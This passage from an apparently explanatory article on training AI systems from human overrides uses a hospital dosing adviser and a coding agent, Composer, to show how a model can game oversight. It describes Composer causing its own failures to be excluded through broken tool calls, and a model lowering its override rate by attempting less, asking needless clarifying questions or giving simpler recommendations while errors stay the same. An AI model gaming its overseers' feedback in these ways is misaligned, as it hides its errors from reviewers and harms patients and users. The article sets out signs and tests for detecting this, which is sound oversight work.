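The method fails if the system can cause the exclusion, as Composer did with its broken tool calls. Developers should exclude only stops unrelated to the system's behaviour, such as planned maintenance, and a person or program outside the system's control should record the reason. They can also compare exclusion rates across tasks. If they exclude 2% of easy tasks and 9% of hard ones, the system may be causing exclusions when it is likely to fail. This safeguard does little for the dosing adviser, which makes one recommendation at a time.

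### Signs that a model is avoiding overrides

None of these safeguards is complete, so developers also need to watch for changes that lower the override rate without improving the work.

| Sign | Dosing adviser | Coding agent | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer attempts | Gives no dose for more patients | Edits code in fewer responses | It now declines cases it can't judge |
| More questions | Asks for another test before recommending a dose | Asks users to clarify clear requests | Requests have become vaguer |
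| Fewer hard recommendations | Suggests a standard dose or a referral more often | Makes small edits where the code needs restructuring | The cases have become simpler |
| Fewer overrides but as many reviewed errors | Doctors object less to equally bad doses | Users keep equally faulty code | Reviewers have seen too few cases to detect an improvement |

Composer, for example, made fewer edits and asked more questions. Singh and colleagues recommend watching for a shift towards less complex recommendations, even in a system too simple for their full method. Developers can rule out a change in patients as the cause of a shift by running the old and new versions on the same past patients. If the new version gives no dose for 12% of them and the old version gives none for 4%, a change in patients can't explain the difference.

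The last sign is the most serious. Suppose the poor adviser's overrides fall from 100 to 70 per 1,000, while reviewers still find that 30% of its doses are wrong. If doctors still reject 40 sound doses, they catch 30 wrong ones instead of 60, and 270 patients get a wrong dose instead of 240.

Reviewers need enough cases before they conclude that the error rate hasn't changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%, they need about 120 randomly chosen recommendations from each version. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 from each.

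### What the hospital should do

The review found careless doctors and an adviser that is wrong about 30% of the time. The hospital's managers want to know whether to train the adviser on the log.

One quick test is to compare two ways of labelling the 1,000 recommendations. In the first, accepted doses are labelled right and overridden ones wrong. In the second, every dose is labelled right, whether or not the doctor accepted it.

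| | Fair adviser, attentive doctors | Poor adviser, careless doctors | Good adviser, distrustful doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels when using doctors' responses | 2% | 28% | 11.2% |
| Wrong labels when ignoring them | 10% | 30% | 2% |

Using the careless doctors' responses as labels is barely better than ignoring the doctors. Responses make the labels more accurate only if more than half of the overrides are right, and here 60% are. Meeting that minimum is not a good reason to train, because the raw log would still label 240 of the adviser's 300 errors as correct.

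The hospital should therefore not train on the log as it stands. It should also stop showing the adviser's recommendations, because about 240 patients in every 1,000 get a wrong dose with a doctor's approval. The adviser can keep running silently while doctors choose doses themselves. Reviewers should check a sample of those doses too, since nobody yet knows how well these doctors prescribe without the adviser.

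Next, the developers should sort half of the 108 confirmed errors by cause and keep the other half for testing. If many of the sorted errors involve missing information, the developers should fix the adviser's inputs first. About 50 cases are enough to reveal a common fault but probably too few to retrain the adviser, so reviewers may have to supply more. Any retraining should start from the hospital's guideline, because staying close to the current adviser would preserve many of its errors.

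The developers can then run the new version silently on fresh patients and have experts review its doses. The hospital should set the highest acceptable error rate before it sees the results. If the adviser passes, doctors can start using it again, with seeded tests on fictitious patients and at least one ward whose responses stay out of training.

Training on doctors' corrections is worth considering if later reviews and tests show that the doctors have become attentive. If their responses were as reliable as those in the table's first column, the log would mislabel only 2% of recommendations, and without training on it, the system would repeat errors that doctors had already corrected.
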